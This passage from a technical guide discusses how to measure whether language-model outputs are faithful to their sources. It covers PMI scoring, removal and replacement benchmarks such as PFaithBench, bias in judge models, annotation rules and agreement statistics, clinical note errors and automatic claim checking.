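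The researchers tested the measure on BEGIN, a set of 11,059 responses, of which human annotators had judged 23.3 per cent fully supported. PMI identified 81.8 per cent of the supported responses in the test portion, but only 60.7 per cent of the responses it marked as supported were correct matches. The harmonic mean of these two figures, F1, is 0.697. The best rival, Q², which generates questions from the response and checks whether the document gives the same answers, reached 0.610. When the researchers left the conversation history out of the formula, PMI's F1 fell to 0.643.

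The FaithDial critic did slightly better than PMI on the Wizard of Wikipedia part of BEGIN, scoring 0.794 compared with 0.771. On TopicalChat it scored 0.039, compared with 0.584 for PMI. The critic's training data came from Wizard of Wikipedia, whereas PMI needs no labelled training examples and so has no particular dataset to overfit.

Still, four in ten of the responses that passed were not fully supported. One possible reason is that log probabilities add across tokens, so the PMI of a reply is the sum of what its parts contribute, and an unsupported clause can raise it. If "Your loan is extended to 30 April" contributes 6.7 and an unsupported clause saying that staff empty the returns box daily contributes 0.1, the total rises to 6.8. Evaluators who use PMI would benefit from checking the contribution of each phrase.

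Nandwani and colleagues computed the probabilities with BLOOM-560m, a small model that had written none of the responses, and found that F1 varied by only 0.02 across eight models of different sizes. Their results therefore support using PMI to check whether the source makes a text likely. To learn whether a particular assistant used its source, the evaluator has to compute both probabilities with that assistant, which requires access to its token probabilities. The BEGIN results do not show how well PMI works for this purpose.

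### Removing the needed fact

*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) built a large removal test from ten existing question-answering datasets. In one item, the passage gives the shares of Dallas commuters who carpooled and who took public transport in 2015, and the question asks which group was larger in 2009. The model is told to reply "unknown" when the passage lacks the answer. Agreement with human annotators on the roughly 2,400 edited passages exceeded 98 per cent. But every question in this test lacks an answer, so a model that always replied "unknown" would get full marks. FaithEval's questions about false sources come from a different dataset, so it is hard to know whether a change in behaviour is due to the source or to the question.

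PFaithBench, released by Zhang and colleagues in October 2026, tests whether a model uses its source by asking each question twice, once with a source K⁺ that contains the answer and once with an edited source K⁻ that doesn't. It has 3,344 such pairs. For questions that require combining several passages, the researchers replaced one necessary passage with an irrelevant one. For the rest, a language model rewrote the passage sentence by sentence to remove the answer, and two postgraduate students checked the result. They rejected 23.8 per cent of the rewrites in one group and 20.9 per cent in the other. Anyone who automates the removal without checking it can expect a similar share of faulty items, and may wrongly penalise models for answering questions that the edited source still answers.

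A judge model sorts every response into correct, wrong or abstention. Writing r⁺ for the response given K⁺ and r⁻ for the response given K⁻, the measures are:

- Over-answering = P(r⁻ is correct or wrong)
- Over-abstention = P(r⁺ is an abstention)
- Leakage = P(r⁻ is correct)
- Decision accuracy = P(r⁺ is correct or wrong, and r⁻ is an abstention)
- Strict accuracy = P(r⁺ is correct, and r⁻ is an abstention)

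Decision accuracy and strict accuracy are pairwise metrics that credit a model for a question only if it behaves properly with both sources. This closes the loophole in FaithEval, because a model that always abstains or always answers scores zero.

In the library example, answering "30 April" after k₃ is deleted counts as both leakage and over-answering, while answering "You can renew it online" counts only as over-answering. Leakage is only a rough measure of memory because a model can guess the right answer, especially if the question offers two options. A wrong answer may also come from memory if what the model learned was wrong or out of date.

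The figures below are percentages, averaged over the four parts of the benchmark. "Thinking" means the model writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers.

| Model | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Correct with K⁺ | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.0 | 7.5 | 76.5 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, thinking off | 27.9 | 6.4 | 78.5 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, thinking on | 56.6 | 2.1 | 81.4 | 33.8 |
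| Qwen3.5-9B, thinking off | 32.1 | 5.6 | 79.5 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, thinking on | 17.3 | 8.6 | 78.4 | 64.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 12.2 | 48.4 | 37.9 | 32.4 |

Gemma-4-31B, one of the better models, still answered nearly a quarter of the questions whose answers the researchers had removed from the source, although the prompt told it to rely on the source and to say "I don't know" otherwise. A model with a low over-answering rate may still abstain too often. Olmo-3-7B abstained when the source lacked the answer, but also on almost half of the questions that the source did answer.

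Zhang and colleagues count 39 models, but they count 12 of them twice, once with thinking and once without. The 27 distinct models all have open weights and at most 70 billion parameters. By the averages in their table, over-answering exceeded over-abstention in 34 of the 39 runs (their text gives 35). The results don't show whether the largest proprietary models behave the same way.

Thinking had a large effect, usually for the worse. With Qwen3.6-27B, it raised correct answers by 2.9 points when the source sufficed and over-answering by 28.7 points when it didn't. Among the twelve models that have both modes, over-answering rose in ten, barely changed in one, and almost halved in Qwen3.5-9B, whose run with thinking had the highest strict accuracy of any. In the larger Qwen3.5-27B, over-answering rose from 30.4 to 53.5 per cent. Extended reasoning doesn't have to make a model over-answer,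 but these results are a good reason to rerun the removal test before turning it on in a source-bound assistant.

Zhang and colleagues offer the models' training as one explanation. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, often rewards correct final answers and treats an abstention as a wrong answer. A model is then more likely to earn a reward by guessing than by saying "I don't know". This is plausible, but the benchmark doesn't test it, and it doesn't explain Qwen3.5-9B's behaviour.

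They tested whether different training would help. They trained four small models with a reward of +1 for abstaining when the source lacked the answer and −1 for answering. When the source contained the answer, the model earned +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for abstaining. They kept this reward fixed and varied the training examples. In one condition, the questions with an adequate source all came from the multi-passage datasets and the questions with an inadequate source from the single-passage dataset. Llama-3.1-8B then answered without an adequate source on 63.4 per cent of multi-passage questions and abstained despite having one on 61.7 per cent of single-passage questions. With the datasets reversed, it abstained on 95.6 per cent of the multi-passage questions that it could have answered, and answered without an adequate source on 83.2 per cent of the single-passage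 ones. It had apparently learned to recognise the dataset rather than to check whether the source contained the answer.

Training on both versions of each question worked much better. Llama-3.1-8B's strict accuracy rose from 30.0 to 61.0 per cent on multi-passage questions and from 39.5 to 75.3 per cent on single-passage ones. It also rose on two groups of questions from a dataset not used in training. Accuracy peaked near an even mix of answerable and unanswerable items. Models trained only on unanswerable items abstained so often that their strict accuracy fell to zero, while both Llama models, when trained only on answerable items, answered every question for which the source had no answer.

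If a company builds its answerable test questions from product manuals and its unanswerable ones from customer emails, a model can score well just by distinguishing manuals from emails. Using test pairs that differ in only one fact removes this cue.

Whether leakage is a fault depends on the instruction. Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024), in *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems*, set out how an ideal system should behave with different kinds of context. If the context is irrelevant but the system knows the answer, they want it to give the answer. PFaithBench would count that as over-answering, because it tells the model to use only the source. An evaluator whose product has no such rule should not use this measure. Shaier and colleagues also first ask the model each question with no source, to separate the facts it already knows from those it doesn't. This step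 is helpful because a removal test can reveal reliance on memory only for facts the model knows.

### Replacing the fact

Anyone building a replacement test needs to check that the edited source supports the new answer and no other, as Ming and colleagues did in FaithEval. If one paragraph of the library's notice gives 7 May and another still gives 30 April, the test instead measures how the model handles a source that contradicts itself.

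Replacement tests can also use pairs of passages. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Encode Once, Answer Many*, made two copies of each passage that differed in a single invented value, and asked the same question about both. They were testing a way to convert documents into adjustments of a model's weights, but for comparison they ran an ordinary small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with the passage in its prompt. This model gave the value in the copy it was shown 93.8 per cent of the time and answered correctly for both copies of a pair 88.6 per cent of the time. Without the passage it was right 0.4 per cent of the time, which confirms that the answers must have come from the source. When the passages instead contradicted a well-known fact, for example by moving a famous landmark, the model followed the passage 84.7 per cent of the time and its memory 11.9 per cent.

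Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) ran a more extensive study on a different task. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, they gave nine open-weight models short lists of facts, written as triples of subject, relation and object, and asked for the same facts in natural sentences. The true facts concerned Czech and Slovak local matters. They made false facts by swapping names, dates and places for others of the same type, and fictional ones by inserting invented names. The models wrote in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers. Because there were over 100,000 texts, judge models rated their faithfulness to the triples on a scale from 1 to 5.

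With Kimi K3 as the judge, texts written from true data averaged 4.49, those from fictional data 4.46 and those from false data 4.44. The gap between true and false data was 0.049, about one per cent of the scale. With DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview as the judge, the gap on the same texts was 0.177.

To decide which judge to trust, the researchers rated 540 of the texts by hand, and later another 108 that had not been used to tune the judges' instructions. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

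| Judge | Agreement on the 540 texts | Agreement on the 108 new texts | Penalty for false data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 0.049 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 | 0.177 |

Claude Opus 5 agreed with the human ratings even more closely, but was too expensive to run on every text. DeepSeek came within one point of the human rating on 80.9 per cent of the 540 texts. Even so, a researcher who relied on its ratings would have reported that models write clearly less faithfully when the data are false, when the apparent difference came from the judge. Kochelka and colleagues thank their anonymous reviewers for motivating them to use a better judge.

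A judge can agree fairly well with people and still get the main finding wrong. Suppose that half the texts come from true data and half from false data, and that the judge's only mistake is to take one point off every sixth text written from false data. Its scores match people's exactly on 92 per cent of all texts and are never off by more than a point. Yet it reports a penalty of 0.17 points for false data where there is none, because all its mistakes fall on the same side of the comparison. Mistakes spread evenly over both halves would have cancelled out. Evaluators therefore need to know whether the judge errs equally on both kinds of source, which overall agreement doesn't show.

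The two judges also disagreed about how often the texts contained errors. Where a large model had classified its own input as false, DeepSeek found unsupported information in 10.7 per cent of the texts and Kimi in 0.7 per cent. It isn't clear why DeepSeek was harsher, but marking down sentences it judged untrue seems to explain little of the difference. When the researchers had it classify the sentences, it classified 44.7 per cent of the false ones as true, and its scores for those it classified as false were only about 0.1 lower than for those it classified as true.

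Even the small penalty in Kimi's ratings may not be real. On the hand-rated texts, Kimi's ratings were higher than people's by 0.35 points for true data and 0.16 for false data, a difference of 0.19, which is about four times the penalty. Kochelka and colleagues deliberately included many difficult cases in these texts, so one can't simply subtract one figure from the other, but they are right that they can't cleanly separate the effect from the judge's bias.

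One limitation of the study is that a source can only conflict with knowledge the model has, and the researchers had picked local facts that models were less likely to know. When asked whether each input was true, false or fictional, the best model was right 54.2 per cent of the time and the small ones did little better than chance. The researchers therefore regrouped the results by how each model had classified the input. Large models averaged 4.94 on inputs they classed as true and 4.92 on those they classed as false. Medium-sized models did slightly better on inputs they classed as false. Only the small models did clearly worse on those inputs, and this is hard to attribute to belief because their classifications were near chance.

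Some outputs departed from the supplied data. When the data gave 2013 as the year of the Battle of White Mountain, Llama 4 Scout wrote the true year, 1620, despite an instruction to preserve every value. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl because that was before Kryl's birth. Such cases barely changed the average scores, and a stronger instruction to treat the data as authoritative changed the mean score by only 0.012.

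### Filling a gap and overriding a fact

PFaithBench found a widespread failure and Kochelka and colleagues found hardly any, but they tested different abilities. When the evaluator removes a fact, the prompt offers no alternative to what the model learned in training. The model has to detect the gap and then decline to answer, which its training may have discouraged. When the evaluator replaces a fact, the new value is in the prompt and the model only has to repeat it. A model can do this very well and still be poor at detecting missing facts.

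The tasks differ as well. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) held the underlying facts constant and varied the task. Conflict between the source and the model's memory had little effect on performance when the task required little knowledge, but substantially reduced it when the task required a lot. Turning triples into sentences surely requires little knowledge, so good results there are little evidence of how well a model can answer questions from a false source.

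One part of PFaithBench pairs each of 791 questions with an original passage and an altered one that gives a false answer. Gemma-4-31B gave the passage's answer 85.5 per cent of the time with the original and 42.1 per cent with the altered version. For Qwen3.6-27B with thinking off, the figures were 88.4 and 47.4 per cent. Gemma abstained on 13.3 per cent of the altered passages and gave some other answer on about 45 per cent. PFaithBench counts all of these other answers as wrong without distinguishing remembered answers from misreadings, so the results don't show how often the model answered from memory instead of the passage.

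These figures are hard to reconcile with those of Zhong and colleagues. In PFaithBench, Qwen3-4B with thinking off gave the altered answer 36.9 per cent of the time, while the closely related model that Zhong and colleagues used followed the passage in 84.7 per cent of conflicts. The passages differ, and PFaithBench also invites the model to abstain. Earlier results on mechanically altered passages showed that the wording of a false source can matter a great deal. It is likely that current models seldom override a supplied fact when they only have to restate it, and that in question answering the rate depends so much on the material that evaluators have to measure it on their own material.

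Over-answering is the more urgent problem for most applications, because a company's documents are far more likely to omit something than to contain an obvious factual error, such as dating a seventeenth-century battle to 2013.

### Whether a model should follow a false source

A replacement test counts it as a success when the model repeats a falsehood placed in the source. This is harmless if evaluators only want to know whether the model uses its source, but it may be a problem if people treat the score as a measure of quality.

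Shaier and colleagues argue that relevant context should always take priority over what the model has learned. The world changes after training ends, so when a document contradicts the model, the document may be newer. Their example is a system that learned that Barack Obama is the current US president. A model often cannot distinguish a false source from one that is newer than its own knowledge, so if it corrects its sources whenever they are surprising, it will also reject newer information that its users supplied.

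The opposing case comes from a medical study, *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026). The study started with 203 questions about whether one treatment works better than another, each paired with the clinical trials that experts had used to answer it. It then replaced the treatment throughout the question and the trials with a nonsense word, an unrelated medicine, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a dangerous substance such as mustard gas or heroin, to create a dataset called MedCounterFact. Nine models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama-3.1-405B, had to say whether the outcome was higher, lower or no different, or choose "uncertain".

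Without the trials, the models chose "uncertain" more often. Mo and colleagues take this as a sign that the models can sometimes recognise an implausible treatment. With the doctored trials in the prompt, the models answered much as they had for the real treatments. No model refused on safety grounds. For the toxic substances, up to 80 per cent of outputs gave no indication of a problem. Some models tried to make sense of the implausible treatments, and one suggested that a "SIM card" might be a flat, possibly absorbable material. In Qwen2.5-7B, the internal representation of "toaster" came to resemble that of a real treatment after about six mentions in the trials.

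Even when the prompt encouraged scepticism, no model chose "uncertain" much more often for the altered treatments than for the real ones; the average difference was always below 13 percentage points. Adding a second model's explicit warning that the evidence was implausible helped only slightly in the two models the researchers tried it on.

The answer "higher" is defensible because the questions ask what "these studies" show. If the doctored trials report better outcomes with heroin, "higher" describes them accurately, and someone compiling a literature review would want that answer. But it should come with a warning, as a competent doctor who received such a paper would report its result and add that something had gone badly wrong with it. Mo and colleagues do not prescribe how models should treat every false source. They object mainly that the models they tested set no limit on the false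 claims they would accept.

A reply can report a source's claim, attribute it to the source, and warn that it conflicts with outside knowledge, but the usual measures penalise such warnings. A strict faithfulness check would mark "heroin is not a treatment for this condition" as unsupported because no trial in the prompt says so. A judge model may also rely on its own knowledge, which could count for or against the reply, as *Task Matters* warns. An evaluator who wants these warnings must exempt them in the scoring rules beforehand and specify how implausible or dangerous a source must be to warrant one. That threshold can be very high for a system that gives a library's opening dates, but not for one used in a hospital.

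## Labelling errors by hand

Written instructions have to tell annotators how to label greetings, opinions and common knowledge, as well as warn them that the source may be false. Otherwise, each annotator will handle these cases differently. The usual procedure is to choose a unit to label, write a rule for what counts as supported, train the annotators, have at least two of them label each item independently, measure their agreement, and resolve the disagreements.

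### Choosing the unit

Annotators can label a whole response, each sentence, each claim, or each span (any stretch of text they choose to highlight), and the choice affects the score. Reply C to the library user was: "Great question! Libraries are wonderful places. Your loan is extended to 30 April, and you can use the returns box at the side door, which is emptied daily." Labelled as a whole, it scores zero because it contains unsupported material. It also scores zero by sentence, because the greeting makes no claim and the other two sentences each contain something the notice doesn't support. By claim, it scores 50 per cent, because the notice supports the loan extension and the returns box but not the daily emptying or the praise of libraries.

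Small units show where the error is, but annotators who check them in isolation can miss errors that arise between sentences. Suppose a summary of the notice reads, "The children's room is shut until June. It reopens on 14 April." Both sentences are copied from the notice, but "it" now refers to the children's room instead of the library. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, had annotators judge whole summaries for this reason. Annotators who label smaller units should still read each one in the context of the full response.

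### The attribution rule

Rashkin and colleagues call their support rule Attributable to Identified Sources. A response r passes if a typical reader would agree with the statement "According to the source, r". Applied to the library replies, with the notice as the source, the test gives these results:

| Reply | The statement to check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | According to the notice, you can renew the book online, or pay the late fee when you return it. | Fails |
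| B | According to the notice, the library will be closed on 20 March. | Passes |
| C | According to the notice, libraries are wonderful places, your loan is extended to 30 April, and you can use the returns box at the side door, which is emptied daily. | Fails |

Reply B passes although it doesn't tell the user what to do, because relevance isn't part of the rule. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks in what era the British Invasion in music happened, and the model lists the bands at its forefront. The document supports the list, so annotators correctly passed the reply.

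The original wording of reply B is "The library will be closed then", and the table replaces "then" with the date from the user's message. Linguists use the term explicature for a paraphrase that spells out what a sentence means in its context. If a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, the reply "25 years old" means that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* was released, so annotators check that statement. "Your loan is extended to 30 April" also passes once annotators read it together with the user's due date.

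Annotators apply the rule in two stages. They first read the response and any conversation without the source, and decide whether they can understand the response. They then read the source and judge whether it supports the response. Rashkin and colleagues found that hiding the source in the first stage was crucial for judging clarity strictly, because a reader who has the source can use it to fill in whatever the response left vague.

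The support judgement is strict too. If the document dates the opening of the New York subway to 1904, a reply of "late 1904" fails. Annotators also have to ignore whether the source is correct. Inference is harder to regulate. In one example, the source gives the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the response gives the trilogy's length as 558 minutes. The sum is right, but to check it an annotator has to add the figures, know that these three films make up the trilogy, and assume that all three figures refer to the cinema versions. The instructions tell annotators to add no assumptions of their own, but no reader can avoid doing so entirely.

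### Common knowledge, opinions and greetings

The attribution rule gives a yes or a no, and it applies only to statements. A greeting or a question has nothing to put after "according to the source". In BEGIN, such replies fall into the generic class. Dziri and colleagues took 12,288 replies from four models, each trained on three dialogue datasets, and asked annotators to choose between three labels:

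- **Fully attributable:** the document supports all the information in the reply.
- **Not attributable:** the reply contains at least some information that the document can't verify, including personal stories and opinions.
- **Generic:** the reply is too bland or unspecific to convey anything new.

For instance, the reply "What else do you know about Zuckerberg?" was labelled generic. Overall, 70.1 per cent of the replies were labelled not attributable and 6.4 per cent generic. Reply C would be labelled not attributable, even though it includes a greeting.

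Bao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FaithBench*, used finer labels for summaries. Annotators highlighted each doubtful span and chose one of the following:

- **Questionable:** people could reasonably disagree about whether it is a hallucination. An example is rounding a delay of 2 hours 45 minutes to "almost 3 hours".
- **Benign:** the passage doesn't support the span, but common sense, general knowledge or reasoning does, and a reader would accept it. An example is adding "Joe" where the passage has only "President Biden".
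- **Unwanted:** the span either contradicts the passage, or is an addition that is neither inferable from it nor true.

Each summary then took the worst label among its spans, with "questionable" ranked worse than "benign". That order is odd, because a benign span is by definition a clear hallucination, while a questionable one may not be a hallucination at all.

The three schemes treat the difficult material as follows.

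| Material | Rashkin and colleagues | Dziri and colleagues, BEGIN | Bao and colleagues, FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge missing from the source | Fails, if annotators are strict | Not attributable, even if true | Benign |
| Inference | Passes if it follows directly from the source | No separate rule | Benign if reasonable but not stated |
| Opinion | Fails unless it is in the source | Not attributable | No rule; the examples differ |
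| Greetings and questions | Outside the rule | Generic | No label, as the task is summarisation |

Written definitions leave annotators a lot of room for judgement. In the 2024 preprint of *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues gave examples with the annotators' explanations. One passage names the director and writers of *Finding Dory* without mentioning that it is a film. A summary that called it a film was labelled benign, because a reader could infer this. Another passage reports 77,984 confirmed cases in China and elsewhere by 22 February 2020. A summary that called them cases of "the disease" was labelled unwanted, because the annotator thought the passage didn't establish this with certainty. Both summaries supplied an obvious word that the passage had left out, and it is hard to see why only one was labelled benign.

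Names cause similar trouble. FaithBench classed adding "Joe" to "Biden" as benign. But when a document referred only to "Veneman" and a reply named Ann Veneman, three of the five annotators working under the attribution rule judged the reply unsupported. Rashkin and colleagues had to set an explicit policy on when a surname is enough.

### Whether a true, harmless addition is an error

The main reason to count such additions as errors is that the user can't tell them from false ones. A model produces true and false details from memory in the same way, and someone who asked for a summary of a document has no reason to check either against other sources. Strict labelling is also more practical, because annotators need only the source. To separate benign additions from unwanted ones, they would have to find out what is true, which for "emptied daily" would mean ringing the library.

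However, readers often want such additions. Calling *Finding Dory* a film makes the summary clearer and misleads nobody, and a metric that penalises it favours models that copy. Counting such additions as errors can also change which model looks better. In FaithBench, 48 per cent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries contained an unwanted hallucination, against 56 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Flash. When questionable and benign spans are also counted, the figures rise to 82.7 per cent for Claude and 69.3 per cent for Gemini. Each figure comes from only 75 summaries, which the researchers selected for difficulty, but the reversal is large enough to matter.

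The best solution is to ask annotators whether the source supports the claim and, if it doesn't, whether the claim is true. An evaluator can then report both a strict and a lenient rate from the same labels. Judging whether a claim is true requires its own standard of evidence. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) labels summaries sentence by sentence and uses the label Out-Dependent for sentences that rely on outside knowledge as well as the document. Annotators who use this label must cite a reliable web page, so they can't accept a claim merely because it sounds familiar.

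### Training annotators

Rashkin and colleagues employed nine full-time annotators, none with a background in linguistics. In a pilot of 50 to 100 items per task, the annotators wrote a justification for every label, and the researchers used these to find misunderstandings and revise the instructions. During the main annotation, the annotators collected difficult cases, and the researchers added their decisions on these to the guidelines.

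A project lead later audited samples of the labels. For summaries, the lead judged 87 per cent of the sampled labels correct in the second batch, 94 per cent in the third and 100 per cent in every later batch. The second and third samples had only about 20 and 47 labels, so the figures are rough, but they are a good reason to relabel early batches once the annotators are used to the task.

Annotation also got faster during the main work. The average time fell from 137 to 73 seconds for a dialogue reply and from 308 to 264 seconds for a summary. With five annotators per item, as in this study, a summary takes 22 minutes of paid work even at the faster speed, so 200 summaries take about 73 hours.

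Pilots can also reveal faults in the material. Bao and colleagues ran one on 30 summaries and found that many passages required knowledge of European sports terms that their annotators lacked, and that others were self-contradictory. They removed such passages before the main round, and later removed others that contained stray captions or advertisements. The final set has 75 passages, each with summaries by ten models.

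Their annotation tool highlights the sentences in the passage closest in meaning to the span the annotator selects, which makes supporting text much quicker to find. It helps less with additions, because the annotator has to read the whole source to establish that no supporting text exists.

### Measuring agreement

Labels are of little use if another trained annotator would have chosen differently. The percentage of items on which two annotators agree is a poor measure of this reliability, because they often agree by chance when one label is very common. Suppose Ana and Ben each label 100 replies from a library assistant.

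| | Ben: supported | Ben: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: supported | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Ana: unsupported | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 90 replies, so the observed agreement, pₒ, is 0.90. But each of them calls 90 per cent of replies supported. If they had handed out labels at random in those proportions, both would have chosen "supported" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of the time and "unsupported" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of the time. The agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is therefore 0.82. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the annotators achieved:

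κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

Kappa is much lower than the 90 per cent agreement because the annotators agreed on only five of the 15 replies in which at least one of them found a fault. If the replies had been evenly mixed, with 45 that both called supported, 45 that both called unsupported and the same ten disagreements, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.80. A low kappa can therefore mean that the annotators are unreliable or that the sample contained few errors, and publishing the full table lets readers see which.

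Krippendorff's alpha applies a similar correction and also handles more than two annotators and missing labels. For Ana and Ben, alpha is 0.45. Rashkin and colleagues reported both raw agreement and alpha. When annotators judged whether news summaries were understandable, pairs of them agreed 80 per cent of the time, but alpha was only 0.46 because most summaries were judged understandable. When they judged whether the article supported the summary, agreement was 89 per cent and alpha was 0.69. For the same judgement about support on replies from Wizard of Wikipedia, agreement was 88 per cent and alpha was 0.79.

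Dziri and colleagues reported an alpha of 0.7 for BEGIN's three labels, with three annotators per reply. FaithBench's alpha was 0.749 for distinguishing consistent summaries from unwanted hallucinations. It fell to 0.679 when "benign" was added as a third class, and to 0.582 when "questionable" was the third class instead and benign summaries counted as consistent. Some decline is natural, since "questionable" is for cases on which people differ.

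The two benchmarks' figures are not comparable. Bao and colleagues chose summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed, which made the task harder. They also had annotators work in two rounds, first alone and then in discussion. Agreement was sometimes as low as zero in the first round and rose considerably in the second, so the published figures probably describe the labels after discussion. To test whether the instructions work, an evaluator should calculate agreement before the annotators confer.

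Even high agreement doesn't make the labels right, because annotators can share a mistake. Two of the researchers on the attribution study carefully labelled 50 dialogue replies and 50 summaries. For whether replies in one of the dialogue datasets were supported, alpha was 0.76 among the annotators but 0.54 between them and the researchers. For whether summaries were understandable, alpha was 0.46 among the annotators and −0.04 between them and the researchers, which is no better than chance. The researchers tended to be stricter, and most disagreements concerned vague wording. The risk of shared mistakes is reason enough to have an expert label a small sample.

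### Settling disputes

A majority vote is the simplest way to settle a disagreement. Dziri and colleagues used one for BEGIN and dropped any reply that got three different labels. This removes some of the most ambiguous replies and makes the benchmark easier than real conversation. A vote also hides how close the decision was. A reply that all five annotators reject gets the same label as one that only three reject, as with Ann Veneman. Rashkin and colleagues suggest that evaluators keep unanimous cases separate from contested ones.

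Discussion can uncover an error that only one annotator noticed, which a vote would discard. But a confident annotator may persuade the others, so Bao and colleagues encouraged their annotators to stand by their own judgements.

*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* had a second annotator review every label. For clear-cut cases, it also flagged a label as a possible mistake whenever any of several language models disagreed with it. This catches slips with little effort, but annotators may defer to the models. Tests of automatic checkers that use these labels would then overstate the accuracy of similar models.

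### Clinical notes

In medicine, the number of errors matters less than whether one could harm a patient. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, designed their labels to capture that risk. They had GPT-4 write clinical notes from transcripts of mock consultations with a family doctor, using 25 transcripts for each of 18 combinations of prompt and workflow. Fifty doctors labelled the notes after passing a questionnaire on the procedure. Two doctors reviewed each of the 450 notes, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. The paper gives no agreement coefficient.

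The doctors checked each sentence of the note against the transcript to find hallucinations, then each sentence of the transcript against the note to find clinically relevant omissions. An error was major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 (notes) | 49,590 (transcripts) |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
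| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Major errors as a share of all errors | 44% | 16.7% |
| Errors per note | 0.4 | 3.8 |

Of the hallucinations, 82 were fabrications and 56 were negations, in which the note denied something clinically relevant. The rest mixed up unrelated topics or invented a cause for a condition.

Asgari and colleagues stress that a hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major, but there were so many more omissions that they accounted for over three times as many major errors. This is hard to see from the two percentages because they have different denominators. The omission rate looks smaller because the transcript includes greetings, repetition and small talk that no doctor would want in a note. Errors per note are easier to compare, and by that measure omissions were nine times as common.

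The 1.47 per cent rate is also low partly because it counts sentences rather than notes. If no note contained more than one hallucinated sentence, 42 per cent of the notes contained one. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarisation, cites hallucination rates from 1.47 to 61.6 per cent. Differences in the unit could explain much of that range.

The 1.47 per cent figure combines results from different prompts, some of them poor, so it doesn't describe any one system. It also seems to include a set of notes that clinicians wrote for comparison, which had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions. Asking GPT-4 to extract a list of facts before writing the note produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes, more than a quarter of the total. One of the best prompts produced one major hallucination and ten major omissions, and another produced two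 major hallucinations and no major omissions. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, whose product the study was helping to improve, and they chose the best prompts using the same 25 transcripts on which they reported the results. Those prompts might well produce more errors on new consultations.

Severity labels are still worth collecting. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, a study of 100 hospital visits, found that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average. The average could be low even if one error in a hundred led to the wrong treatment, and a separate count of major errors would show such cases.

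### Labelling a conversation

Annotators can check a summary against one document, but a dialogue reply may also draw on earlier turns in the conversation. Under the attribution rule, annotators use these turns to interpret a reply, but the document alone must support it. Rashkin and colleagues often saw models repeat an earlier turn instead of using the document. In one case, a user asked which other album The Verve had released, and the model repeated a sentence from its first answer, about the album the user had already mentioned. All five annotators marked the reply as unsupported.

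Annotators are right not to count the assistant's own earlier claims as evidence. Suppose the library assistant wrongly says that the library reopens on 1 April. The user writes, "Then I'll bring the book in on 2 April", and the assistant replies, "Yes, the desk will be open." The second reply agrees with the conversation, but the notice contradicts it. If annotators relied on the earlier turn, they would label the second reply as supported.

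Facts about the user's own situation are the exception, and annotators need the whole conversation to check them. BEGIN's annotators saw only the previous turn, which was fair to models that had also received only that turn. But if a current assistant correctly referred to something the user mentioned ten turns earlier, annotators who saw only the previous turn would think it was made up.

Users can also repeat an assistant's error back to it. In one of the conversations that Rashkin and colleagues used, the user asks where John Adams practised law and the assistant answers "Harvard". The user then asks what happened after Adams practised law at Harvard. The passage supplied for the next reply mentions Harvard only as the university that gave Adams a degree. The reply describes Adams's legal training under a lawyer in Worcester but does not correct the mistake.

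If the library assistant gives the wrong reopening date once and relies on it in three later replies, annotators labelling each turn will count four errors, although the model misread the notice only once. They should mark the later three as repeats so that evaluators can report both figures. An evaluator can test whether a later error depends on the first by correcting the earlier turn and having the model answer again.

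## Checking claims automatically

Hand labelling is too slow for thousands of responses, so evaluators use software to check most of them. Automatic checkers usually split the response into claims, find the part of the source relevant to each one, decide whether that text supports the claim, and combine the verdicts into a score. They differ mostly in how they decide on support, with methods ranging from counting shared words to prompting a large language model.

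### From response to score

The simplest score is claim precision, the number of supported claims divided by the number of claims. The three library replies come out like this:

| Reply | Claim | Support in the notice | Claim precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The user can renew the book online | none | 0/2 |
| | The user can pay a late fee on returning it | none | |
| B | The library will be closed on 20 March | k₁, k₂ | 1/1 |
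| C | The loan due on 20 March now runs to 30 April | k₁, k₂, k₃ | 2/3 |
| | The user can use the returns box at the side door | k₄ | |
| | Someone empties the box daily | none | |

Reply B gets full marks despite its omission, as it did under the attribution rule.

Reply C scores 67 per cent with this checker, up from 50 in the hand labelling, because the checker discards the opinion that libraries are wonderful places. Two checkers can agree on every fact in a reply and still report different scores if they extract different claims, so a published score should include its extraction rule.

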